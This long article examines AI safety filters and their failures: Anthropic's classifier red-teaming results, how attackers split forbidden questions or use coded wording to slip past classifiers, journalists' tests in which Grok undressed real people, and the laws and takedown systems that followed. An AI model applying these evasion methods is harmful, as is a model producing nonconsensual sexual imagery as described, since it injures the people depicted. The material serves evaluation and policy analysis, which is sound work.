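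Anthropic's first prototype shows that a system with a low threshold for blocking can refuse too many requests to be usable in a product. The company invited 405 people to attack it, offered up to $15,000 for a successful report, and estimates that participants spent about 4,700 hours trying. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a field, because someone without expertise would need help with many steps of making a weapon. No reported attack got answers to all ten test questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude's public website.

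For the next version, the researchers expanded the list of permitted content and chose new thresholds. They tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on wrong refusals. One limit was an increase of at most half a percentage point in refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats.

This version blocked over 95 percent of automated attacks that sought information about chemical weapons, compared with 14 percent for a model with refusal training alone. It refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7 percent more computation. Refusals rose to about 1.74 percent of traffic when Sharma and colleagues extended the improved method to biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Human attackers had not targeted the improved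 versions, so the 95 percent figure may overstate how well they would block people who adapt their attacks.

A filter that often fails can still be valuable against a project that takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues sketch a model in which an attacker has a 60 percent chance of a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. The chance of getting detailed answers at all of ten independent steps is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. This estimate is optimistic, since a jailbreak that works on one step will often work on the next, and an attacker may fill some gaps from books. The effect doesn't help against intimate deepfakes, which take only one successful request.

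### A cheaper classifier that reads both sides

Anthropic's researchers later found two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could split a forbidden question and scatter the parts through harmless material to get it past the request classifier. They could also get the model to answer in coded wording that an answer classifier could hardly interpret without seeing the question. Such attacks make the model less useful to the attacker. One cut a Claude model's score on a hard science test from 74 percent to 49 percent, and another cut it to 32 percent. The gap suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

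Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but needed 50 percent more computing than the two older classifiers combined. To reduce the computing, they put a lighter check in front of it. In their final design, this check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes as it writes. The probe adds almost no computing and sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block. Because an alarm from the probe leads to a second check instead of a refusal, the probe can be oversensitive.

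| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a large classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the fall in cost. The 2025 version of the filter added roughly a quarter to the cost of running a model, while the newest adds less than 1 percent, so cost is no longer a strong reason for a big provider to leave such a filter out.

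The evidence on security is encouraging but more limited. The three newer systems can't be reliably ranked, because attackers found only one, two and five serious jailbreaks in them and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of attempts. However, expert attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with a small and a large classifier, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Testers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also attacked versions of the system.

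The refusal rate is also easy to misread. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05 percent with the 2025 system's 0.38 percent, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073 percent of requests, so the improvement over that version is modest. The 0.05 percent also counts every request the system flagged, presumably including some real attempts to get weapon instructions.

### Asking image generators to undress people

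Journalists have provided most of the public evidence on whether image generators refuse to undress real people. Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test in January 2026, after X announced new curbs on Grok. Nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another, asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, and told Grok that the subjects had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts, and with 29 of 43 in a second round later that month. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined all of the same or nearly identical prompts.

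The test shows that refusing such requests was technically possible in January 2026, and that Grok's behaviour was not typical of the industry. But it was an easy test for the other three, because the reporters said they had no consent, which a real harasser would leave out. Weeks before the test, WIRED found people using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures, according to Mwende (2025) in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*. Users were trading advice on Reddit about which wordings worked.

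Later tests found more gaps. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that other generators blocked the test prompts, except that Gemini rejected one but produced a picture of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand. In July 2026 the security company Mindgard showed that a simple prompt could make Grok produce sexual or violent content without asking for it. The same prompt had already worked on ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). None of these reports says how often an ordinary user who keeps trying would succeed.

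A larger experiment helps explain why wording matters so much. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combined each of 660 pictures, half of them harmless and half showing content such as violence, hate symbols or sex, with nine instructions. Some instructions were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness, some asked the system to blur or tone down sensitive content, and some asked it to add or emphasise harmful content. Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image refused 87.1 percent of the harmful instructions, and OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini refused 81.6 percent.

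The picture made almost no difference to those refusals. Gemini allowed 13.1 percent of harmful instructions when the picture was safe and 12.7 percent when it was unsafe. OpenAI's model refused every request with one of the harmful instructions but allowed a third of those with another, although a moderation tool had rated the two as equally risky. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model was reacting to particular words. A harasser who learns to avoid those words could succeed much more often than average.

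Sexual pictures were an exception. Across all nine instructions, Gemini allowed edits to 24.4 percent of the unsafe sexual images, compared with 65.2 percent of the safe images in the same category. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the long development of nudity detectors. These detectors should help when someone uploads a nude picture, but they can't flag an ordinary photograph of a clothed woman at the request stage. The service then has to rely on the wording of the request and on its check of the finished image. Both models are older and smaller than the best generators of late 2026, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

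The researchers also ran Qwen, an Alibaba image editor, on their own computers, where it refused no requests. Alibaba's hosted version of the same model blocked 61.9 percent of requests involving unsafe sexual pictures. The blocked requests returned error messages, which suggests that a filter around the model blocked them.

### The missing information about consent

A request does not show whether the person pictured consented, so these systems tend to check for bare skin instead. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) describes a Guardian test in which ChatGPT and Grok removed a woman's hijab on request but refused to remove a dress. Gemini at first declined to remove the hijab, citing consent, but uncovered the woman's hair when the reporter asked it to make her look more "western". The woman was AI-generated, but for a real woman who covers her hair in public, such a picture could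 be as much of a violation as a bikini picture would be for someone else.

One solution would be to give the model a record of what the person has agreed to. Ren (2026), in *Consent as Continuing Governance*, tried this with Ren's own face and five chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each request came with a licence record showing that Ren had agreed, refused, withdrawn permission or agreed only to some other use, or that no licence existed. In the main test, when the prompt also stated that any use needs valid permission, the chatbots approved all 60 authorised requests and none of the 540 unauthorised ones. They did not accept a requester's claim that Ren had agreed verbally.

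Without the stated rule, the chatbots complied with 12 of 75 unauthorised requests, even though they had the record. They also sometimes confused a picture's origin with permission to use it. When no licence existed, adding a note about the picture's origin raised approvals from 0 of 29 to 5 of 30. All five involved an AI-generated portrait of Ren, so the chatbots may have assumed that AI-generated pictures need no one's permission.

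Ren's study covers one person's face, and the chatbots gave written decisions or drafted image instructions rather than making pictures. Still, it suggests that current models can follow a consent rule when given both the rule and the facts. Getting facts that the provider can trust is harder, because the records in the experiment were plain text and a harasser could type a false one. A reliable system would need a way for people in photographs to register their wishes and for the service to match a face to the right record. That could require a large database of faces, which has its own privacy risks.

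Purpose is just as hard to establish for text. A provider could allow detailed questions from virologists after checking that they work at a real laboratory, and keep a stricter filter for everyone else. But students, independent researchers and scientists at small institutions might struggle to prove who they are.

### Who gets refused, and who goes unprotected

Wrong refusals fall mainly on people whose legitimate work resembles harmful activity, and an average refusal rate doesn't show this. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers added more wrong refusals on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did. If 1 percent of requests concerned chemistry or biology and all of a system's refusals fell on them, an overall refusal rate of 0.05 percent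 would mean that 5 percent of those requests were refused.

Image editors also refuse some harmless requests. Yang and colleagues report that Gemini refused 3.6 percent of harmless edits to everyday photographs, and OpenAI's model refused 0.7 percent. The rates rose to about 11 and 7 percent for safe pictures that touched on sensitive themes such as violence, politics or illness. Journalists, health educators and campaigners use such pictures more than most people do.

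Both systems also refused about one in five requests to blur or tone down an unsafe picture. Someone who wants to hide the identifying details in an abusive image before showing it to a lawyer could be refused. A filter that judged the likely result as well as the original picture could allow many of these edits, because the output would be less harmful than the input.

Models can also fail to refuse harmful requests more often for some groups than for others. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports some evidence that Meta's image generator was less likely to refuse requests for "seductive" images of Black girls than of White or Asian girls. A provider that checks only its overall refusal rate would not notice this difference. To find it, the provider would have to run the same request with different subjects and compare the results.

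## Grok's undressing images and the bans on nudification tools

On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, X launched a feature for altering photographs of real people, which could remove clothes, add a bikini or put someone in a sexual position. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January, sixteen days after the launch. Other big chatbots refused plain requests to undress people that Grok accepted in January 2026, so X could have blocked such requests when it launched the feature.

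X had warnings before it introduced the technical restrictions. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted the company on 5 January, nine days earlier, to ask how the images had spread on such a scale. X had also done little to prepare. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. The chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. The EU's Digital Services Act requires X to publish yearly reports on the risks of its service. None of the three it has produced mentions Grok, and one rated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item".

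### Counting the pictures

The best-known count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok had generated on X between 29 December and 9 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised. That is 65 percent, which the CCDH scaled up to about 3 million images in 11 days, or an average of 190 a minute. The CCDH also estimated that 23,338 sexualised images appeared to show children.

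With a sample this large, chance could shift the 65 percent by less than one percentage point either way. The estimate for children is less precise because it implies that the sample contained only about 100 such images. Allowing for chance alone, the true figure could be between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, but 23,000 is a central estimate, not a minimum, and it is based on how old people looked rather than on a legal finding about each picture.

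The CCDH's definition of a sexualised image affects the estimate more than sampling error does. It counted people in swimwear and underwear as well as more explicit pictures. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented. Some of the 3 million images may therefore show invented people, consenting adults, or people who were already wearing swimwear in the original photograph. A larger sample would not correct for any of this, or for mistakes by the software that classified the images. However, the count covers only images on X, so it misses those made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

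The New York Times (2026) was more cautious, and put the number of posts that probably showed women in a sexualised way at 1.8 million or more, which is at least 41 percent of the total. The CCDH's total is much higher, but it covers 11 days instead of nine and is not limited to women. Its figure for women alone was almost 2 million, close to the newspaper's. A smaller study by the research group AI Forensics, described in Computer Weekly, examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53 percent of the images, and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women.

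Fontana and colleagues estimate that about 3 percent of Grok's public image conversations sexualised a real person without consent. The CCDH did not check whether the people shown were real or had consented. A count that considers consent is more useful for judging how many people Grok wronged, though outsiders can only infer consent from what people post. The larger counts better show how much sexual imagery X allowed its chatbot to publish. Even 3 percent of 4.6 million would be 138,000 pictures, if that rate applied to those 11 days.

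### What changed after each restriction

Limiting the feature on X to paying users on 9 January reduced the number of people who could use it and made those who remained easier to trace through their payment details. But the Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* found that Grok's website still produced undressing images, including of minors, for visitors who had not logged in or given a bank card. A harasser could therefore avoid the limit by using the website. Where the site asked for the user's age, ticking a box was enough.

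The restrictions of 14 January seem to have had a larger effect on X than on Grok's chatbot and standalone app. When Reuters tested Grok later that month, its public account on X was no longer producing as many sexualised images, according to the Irish Examiner. But the chatbot still made them for Reuters' reporters in most attempts, and Engadget reported that the standalone app continued to undress real people in images.

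Blocking new images does not remove those Grok has already published unless the company also searches for them. The CCDH found that 29 percent of the sexualised images of minors were still up after X had begun adding its restrictions, though this figure is rough because it presumably refers to the hundred or so images in its sample. Months after xAI's pledge, IBTimes UK reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

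The drop on X cannot all be due to the technical block, because the limit to paying users had already excluded many people. Other things also changed in those two weeks. Newspapers were covering the story, several governments had opened investigations, and some users may have stopped because they feared prosecution or because the novelty had worn off. The CCDH's count can't be used to measure the block's effect, since it ends on 9 January, before the main restrictions.

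In late January, Grok's public account had mostly stopped producing such pictures, while its private chatbot would still make them for anyone who asked. Both operated amid the same publicity and threat of prosecution, so the difference suggests that X's rules blocking the pictures on the account had a real effect. The comparison doesn't show how many people moved from the account to the chatbot, because nine reporters' prompts can show what the chatbot will do, but not how often the public asks it to. If most of the harassers switched to the app, the block spared victims an instant public audience, but the pictures were still made.

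The effect of the delay is easier to estimate. The CCDH's average rate works out to about 270,000 sexualised images a day. If that rate was steady, an equally effective block on 1 January would have kept about 2.2 million of the 3 million images off X by 9 January. Some of those images were harmless, and some users would have made theirs elsewhere. But no takedown team could plausibly have reviewed images as fast as Grok made them. The block was the only measure fast enough, and it would have been much more valuable before launch.

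### The European ban

Legislators responded by regulating the tools as well as the people who use them. In the European Union, a new prohibition in the AI Act took effect on 2 December 2026. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), which quotes the text, the prohibition covers AI systems that generate or alter CSAM. It also covers systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's consent.

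The ban applies to anyone who puts such a system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act generally exempts individuals who use a system for purely personal purposes, so it mainly covers companies, and national criminal law still has to cover individual harassers.

One defence open to an accused company, except in cases of CSAM, is to show that the person pictured gave "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to that particular generation or alteration. A ticked box saying that the user has permission would hardly prove this, because the consent has to come from the person pictured. Since most services have no reliable way to check, many will probably refuse all such requests, including those from adults who want a nude picture of themselves.

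The company can also point to its safeguards. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) explains that providers may not put AI systems on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against making this material, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. On this reading, a general image generator does not break the law every time a clever user gets past a good filter. But nobody yet knows exactly how good the filter has to be. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

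The wording may not cover much of what happened on X. A picture that puts a clothed woman in an opaque bikini shows neither her intimate parts nor a sexually explicit activity. Julie Yukari's harassers asked for that kind of picture. The guidelines could interpret the terms broadly, and a company would find it harder to defend pictures with transparent clothing. But a provider that complied only with the narrowest reading could still allow many of the images that the CCDH counted.

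Some critics doubt that Europe needed a new law. Vergnolle points out that the Digital Services Act already required X to assess and reduce the risks of its service, and asks whether enforcing that duty vigorously would have been better than adding another. This criticism is fair for Grok on X but weaker for undressing apps unconnected to a social network. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains that the Digital Services Act can bind only online platforms and search engines, so a separate app may fall outside it. The AI Act's ban fills that gap, at least for companies that European authorities can identify and fine.

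### Minnesota's law and xAI's lawsuit

Minnesota went further than the EU in one respect when its legislature voted 197 to one to ban nudification technology, as Megan Hurley and other victims had asked. It was the first such state law in the United States, and MPR News (2026) describes it as a ban on the use, advertisement and dissemination of the technology. A company that breaks it faces a penalty of $500,000 for each violation, according to *xAI challenges Minnesota’s landmark law prohibiting ‘nudification’ tech* (So, 2026).

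xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law was due to take effect. FOX 9's *Minnesota sued over nudification law by Elon Musk-led AI company* quotes its complaint, which calls the law an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". xAI says it already forbids users to make nude or sexualised images of people without consent, and has sued some who got around its technical blocks. It also objects that the law would make a platform liable even if it had taken good-faith, state-of-the-art steps to prevent the images, as Mealey's' *X.AI Sues, Seeks To Block Minnesota ‘Nudification’ Law* (2026) reports.

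Under the overbreadth doctrine in American law, a court can strike down a statute that forbids a substantial amount of protected speech compared with the speech it may legitimately forbid, even if the company challenging it did something the state could punish. A law that singles out speech by its content must usually serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Protected images could include a nude portrait the sitter asked for, or a cartoonish picture of a naked politician that nobody would mistake for a photograph.

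In its complaint, xAI described kindergarten teachers using Grok to make colouring pages of dinosaurs. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion* (2026) that the law is narrow and bans AI-generated sexual images, not pictures of dinosaurs. This doesn't resolve the harder question of how a company should behave when its filter is good but imperfect.

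In OpenAI's own test, about one in 200 prompts designed to produce forbidden sexual images succeeded. If people in Minnesota made 10,000 similar attempts on a service in a year, the same failure rate would produce about 50 forbidden images. The service would owe about $25 million if each image counted as a violation. If xAI is right that good faith is no defence, a cautious company might stop editing photographs of people in Minnesota altogether, and lawful users would lose that tool too.

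The best argument for strict liability is Shavell's point that the threat of paying can lead a company to take more care than a regulator would require. The European approach spares a careful company from paying for rare failures, but officials have to decide what counts as careful, and they may fall behind the technology. A small penalty per image for companies with good safeguards, and a large one for those without, would keep much of the incentive, reduce the pressure to withdraw lawful features, and address the strongest part of xAI's objection.

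The courts have so far mainly considered whether the law can apply while the case continues. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge denies X.AI’s attempt to stop Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused xAI a temporary restraining order on 31 July, the day before the law took effect. The judge later refused a preliminary injunction too, finding that the state had an evident interest, which xAI did not dispute, in curbing the generation of these images, according to the Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The judge also said that xAI's wait of nearly three months after the law's enactment before suing "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm".

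xAI had to show that being unable to generate images would harm it irreparably, which is the claim victims usually make about the images themselves. American courts often treat even a short loss of free speech as irreparable, so xAI might have done well on this point if it hadn't delayed. CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports that a federal appeals court later sided with xAI and put the law on hold. The pause doesn't decide whether the law is constitutional, but it stops the state from enforcing the law against anyone's tool for now.

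### Britain's divided responsibility

British law deals separately with the person who asks for a picture and the platform that shows it. Since February 2026, it has been an offence to create or request an intimate deepfake, unless the person doing so reasonably believed the subject had consented. The Online Safety Act 2023 covers platforms where users can encounter what other users post. It requires them to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material, and remove such content swiftly once they know about it.

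Under the "proportionate" standard, a single illegal image does not prove a breach if the platform's systems were reasonable for the risk. If they were not, Ofcom can fine the company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious continuing cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw their services, or to make internet providers block the site in Britain.

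These duties fit Grok's account on X fairly well, because it posted its pictures where other users would see them. They fit a private chatbot poorly, because its pictures may not reach anyone except the user who requested them. The same model could therefore fall under the Act when it answered publicly on X but largely outside it in a separate app. Ofcom acknowledged in February 2026 that the Act has limits for AI chatbots. The British government announced in December 2025, shortly before X launched its editing feature, that it would make creating or supplying nudification tools a crime. Such an offence would apply wherever the user saw the picture.

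### The investigations of X

Ofcom opened its formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), and set aside its assessment of the duties to protect children from harmful content without making findings on them. It had found that accounts without age verification could sometimes reach pornography on X, but this was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it. Ofcom is still gathering evidence on the illegal content duties and has not issued a provisional notice of contravention, which would set out its case against X and let the company respond. It aims to publish another update before the end of 2026.

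The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act. Its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), says it will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before deploying features that could greatly change those risks. The reporting duty comes closest to a requirement to build the block first, because it applies before any user has made a picture. Vergnolle looked at how the two services are connected and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it even if X argues that Grok is a separate product.

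By early December 2026, the Commission had not reached a decision either. Vergnolle says the American government is pressing Europe to enforce the Act less strictly, and fears that a weak result would make it harder to act on harms that are less obviously illegal than CSAM. Nobody yet knows whether the fines in these laws would have made X act sooner.

Regulators affected X's behaviour before reaching any verdict. X first responded to the outcry by limiting access to paying users, then changed course under pressure from European regulators, according to a Guardian report carried in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*. A Commission official said even the later measures were not convincing. The threat of punishment probably helped bring about the block of 14 January, but by then Grok had been making the pictures for more than two weeks.

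## Notice and takedown: how fast and how completely images are removed

The restrictions that X placed on Grok in January 2026 did not remove the pictures Grok had already posted or the copies people had saved. Victims rely on takedown to get those pictures removed. Takedown can be quick, but its speed depends heavily on who hosts the image and which law backs the request. In a 2024 experiment, X removed some fake nudes within about a day and left others up for at least three weeks, depending on which form the researchers used to report them.

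### The steps of a takedown

Somebody has to find an image before it can be taken down, and this often happens by chance. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a victim may then pay a company to look for more.

The victim then has to work out how to complain. Large platforms usually have a form for reporting intimate images. A victim who owns the copyright in the picture can instead send a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American law that requires websites to remove infringing material when the owner asks. Copyright normally belongs to whoever took the photograph, so a victim can use this law to remove a stolen selfie but not a picture that an ex-partner took. It rarely works for deepfakes, because the person shown is unlikely to own the copyright in an AI-generated image. Some small sites offer no way to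 contact them.

Reporting an image also means handing over personal details. In 2024, X asked for official identification on its form for non-consensual nudity. On its copyright form, it asked for a street address, a link to the original image and a legal declaration. X passed the copyright complainant's name and address to the user who had posted the picture, so a stalker who had posted one could learn where his victim lived.

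A moderator or an automated system then reviews the report. X allows adults to post consensual sexual images, so the reviewer can't decide based on nudity alone. The reviewer has to judge whether the person complaining is the person pictured and whether she agreed to the posting, neither of which can be determined from the image.

If the reviewer accepts the report, the host deletes the reported post but may leave copies of the image up. Before their main experiment, Qiwei and colleagues posted duplicate images on X and reported one of each pair. The unreported copy stayed up, even when the same account had posted both.

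The last step is deindexing, in which a search engine drops the page from its results. Anyone with the page's address can still open it, but deindexing can stop an employer from finding it by searching for the victim's name. It is sometimes the only help available when the host ignores her request.

Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025), in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, interviewed 13 victims and concluded that reporting was "hostile, opaque, and ineffective". Victims had to fit complicated abuse into the narrow categories on reporting forms, and platforms responded inconsistently. Thirteen interviews cannot show how common these problems are, but they suggest that the time from report to removal captures only part of the burden. It leaves out the work of making the report and everyone who gave up before sending one.

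### The 48-hour rule

Until recently, American law gave copyright owners a much stronger claim to have material removed than it gave people whose intimate images somebody had posted. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, was meant to change that. Platforms had a year to prepare, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing their removal duties on 19 May 2026.

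The Act covers websites and apps that mainly host user posts, including social networks and image-sharing services. They must offer a clear way to request removal, and must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it or that person's representative. The duty applies to real photographs and to "digital forgeries", meaning images made or altered with software or AI (FTC, 2026).

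A valid request must be in writing and include a signature, enough information to locate the image, a short statement that the person believes in good faith that the image was published without consent, and contact details. The time limit starts only when the platform has all of this. Suppose someone posts a deepfake at noon on Monday, and the victim discovers it on Thursday. She sends a request without a link, the platform asks for one, and she supplies it at noon on Friday. The platform then has until noon on Sunday, so the image could stay up for six days without the platform breaking the law.

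Platforms must also remove copies, though it is unclear how hard they have to look for them. The FTC describes a duty to remove "known identical copies", while Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* quotes the Act's requirement to "make reasonable efforts to identify and remove" duplicates. On a narrow reading, a platform must remove only the copies it already knows about. On a broader reading, it would have to search its own service, which fingerprint matching makes fairly easy. Neither reading clearly covers a cropped version, and a new deepfake made from the same holiday photograph is not a copy. A copy on another company's site requires a separate request.

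A platform that breaks the rule risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, none of which goes to the victim. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) advises victims to complain at TakeItDown.ftc.gov if 48 hours pass without a removal or a reply. According to FTC guidance for consumers, the agency also accepts complaints about platforms whose request form is missing or broken, and lets someone else complain with the victim's permission. A complaint may help the agency build a case, but it doesn't take the image down.

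### Enforcement since May 2026

The FTC began enforcement the week before the deadline, when its chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, Reddit and X, to remind them of their duties (FTC, 2026). The Record reports that the agency also told companies to give each request a number so that victims could track it, and to share fingerprints of reported images with nonprofits that pass them to other platforms.

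On 20 May the FTC (2026) sent warnings to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, saying that they appeared to have no removal process. The removal duty fits these companies poorly, because an undressing site could add a removal request form and delete the pictures on its own pages while its customers kept the files they had downloaded and made more. The FTC threatened penalties in the letters but did not impose any, and it does not appear to have announced a case against a platform since. In June the Justice Department went further against some publishers of deepfakes by seizing several of their websites (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026).

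The best public check on compliance covered reporting forms but did not measure removals. The news outlet Indicator examined 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May. By the deadline, it had found some way to report intimate deepfakes on all of them except Apple's App Store. Some were awkward to use. Bluesky, for example, put the option under "Adult content" and seemed to require an account, so a victim without one would have had to join to report a picture of herself. Indicator also cites a review by Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, which found that ads for paid removal services could push the free official forms down the search results.

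These changes help people who previously could not find a form. But nobody seems to have published a test of how quickly platforms have removed images since the Act took effect. The existing measurements predate May 2026, so they are best used as a baseline.

### Fifty fake nudes on X

The clearest of these measurements comes from an experiment on X. In 2024, Qiwei and colleagues used an image generator to create nude pictures of five women who did not exist, and checked with facial recognition and reverse image searches that none resembled a real person. They posted all five pictures from each of ten nearly identical accounts, making 50 posts. They reported 25 posts as non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement. In the main message of both kinds of report, they wrote that the sender did not consent to the posting and wanted the photo removed immediately.

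X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours, taking 20.3 hours on average. It removed none of the 25 in the nudity group during the three weeks the researchers watched. It also temporarily suspended the five accounts in the copyright group and emailed them about the complaints. The five accounts in the nudity group received no penalty or message, although X's policy called for immediately and permanently suspending the original poster of such images.

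X removed all the copyright-reported pictures of a given woman within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals may reflect only about five separate decisions. Even so, if the two reporting routes worked equally well, a split of five to none would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

Qiwei and colleagues attribute the difference between the routes to the law. The DMCA gave X a legal reason to act on copyright notices, whereas its nudity policy was voluntary. That is probably the main reason, but the reports also differed in other ways. The researchers had to add legal language to the copyright notices after a shorter version failed in a trial. The nudity form asked for official identification, which the women pictured did not have because they were invented, and this could have counted against some reports. The experiment also covered only one platform, and every picture showed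 a young white woman.

The zero removals are the more relevant result for most victims of deepfakes, because they generally cannot claim copyright in a picture that someone else generated and so could not use the route that worked so well in the experiment. The Act now backs the other route with a federal penalty. If legal pressure explains the difference, X should have become much faster at removing images reported that way since May 2026, and repeating the experiment would show whether it has.

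### Seventy thousand reported pages

X has staff and lawyers, but many intimate images are on much smaller sites. *A Law of One's Own* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tracked what happened to web pages after someone complained about them. It used Lumen, a Harvard University archive where companies such as Google send the takedown notices they receive. The study covered 1,564 notices listing 70,502 web addresses. All but 50 were commercial notices, mostly meant to stop people from giving away work that performers sold. The 50 private notices concerned things like a selfie that an ex-boyfriend had posted.

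The researchers checked daily whether each page still loaded and whether Google still listed it. For notices with more than 50 addresses, they checked a random 50. They watched for about four weeks but included notices that were already up to four weeks old, so they could estimate removal rates up to 61 days after a complaint.

| Pages and time since the notice | Gone from the host | Gone from Google Search |
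|---|---|---|
| All pages, 2 days | 4% | 10% |
| Commercial pages, 7 days | 6.5% | 31% |
| Private pages, about a week | 36% (day 6) | 87% (day 7) |
| All pages, 61 days | 47% | Over 99.9% |

Google took a median of 11.37 days to drop a page, and dropped 10.32 percent within 48 hours, according to the paper's detailed results. The abstract gives the median as 11.7 days, and the introduction gives the 48-hour share as 11.7 percent, so one number was probably entered in the wrong place.

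Private images disappeared faster than commercial ones. The share of private pages still on their hosts fell from 95 percent on day 5 to 64 percent on day 6, and levelled off at 39 percent by day 50. There were only 50 notices, so one site removing many pages at once could explain the sudden drop. Google had dropped 58 percent of the private pages by day 3, well above its overall average, but many people would still have waited longer than 48 hours.

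The 4 percent figure shows how little had changed on the hosting sites two days after someone complained to Google. It does not show how often those sites comply with takedown notices, because the notices in the archive went to Google and the researchers had no record of whether the small sites hosting the images had received notices too. Some victims may have written to the host weeks earlier, and others may never have contacted it.

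The study does show where enforcement will be difficult. Qiwei and colleagues used private notices from the previous two years to identify 13 of the worst sites, judged by the number of complaints and reported pages. Twelve were not among the 2,500 most visited adult sites in the United States, yet each of the 13 attracted between 1.6 million and 55 million visits a month. Ten had a page for copyright complaints, but the complaints may not have been read. A site like this has little public reputation to protect, and if its owners are anonymous or live abroad, the FTC may have trouble collecting a fine. A victim may get more help from Google, which appeared to deindex nearly every reported page eventually.

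### The slowest cases and the images that return

Removal can be much faster when the law is clear and software sends the notices. No one has to prove a lack of consent to have CSAM removed, for example. Project Arachnid, which searches the web for CSAM, reported in 2021 that the median time companies took to remove an image after a notice was less than 24 hours.

However, 10 percent of removals took more than 42 days, far longer than the median. Those cases alone would put the average above four days, even if every other image came down instantly.

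Images also came back. Project Arachnid found that 48 percent of the images it detected were ones it had already flagged to the same company. A company can therefore have an excellent record of answering notices and still host the same image repeatedly. Counting removals would even make it look more responsive. To stop an image from returning, the company also needs hash matching.

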